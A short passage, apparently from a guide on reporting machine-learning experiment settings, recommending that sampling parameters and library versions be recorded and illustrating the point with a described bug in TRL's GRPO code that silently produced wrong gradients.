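| Sampling temperature and any limits on which tokens the model can draw, in training and in each test, plus n, λ or the guidance weight | Safety results may not hold at other settings |

The library version belongs on the list because both bugs and defaults can differ between versions. *Evaluation Blindness* describes an error in TRL's GRPO code that replaced a separate correction for each token with an average over the whole response. The affected runs had wrong gradients throughout, but their loss fell normally and the policy appeared to improve. The error went unnoticed until a contributor compared the code with DeepSeek-V3's published specification.
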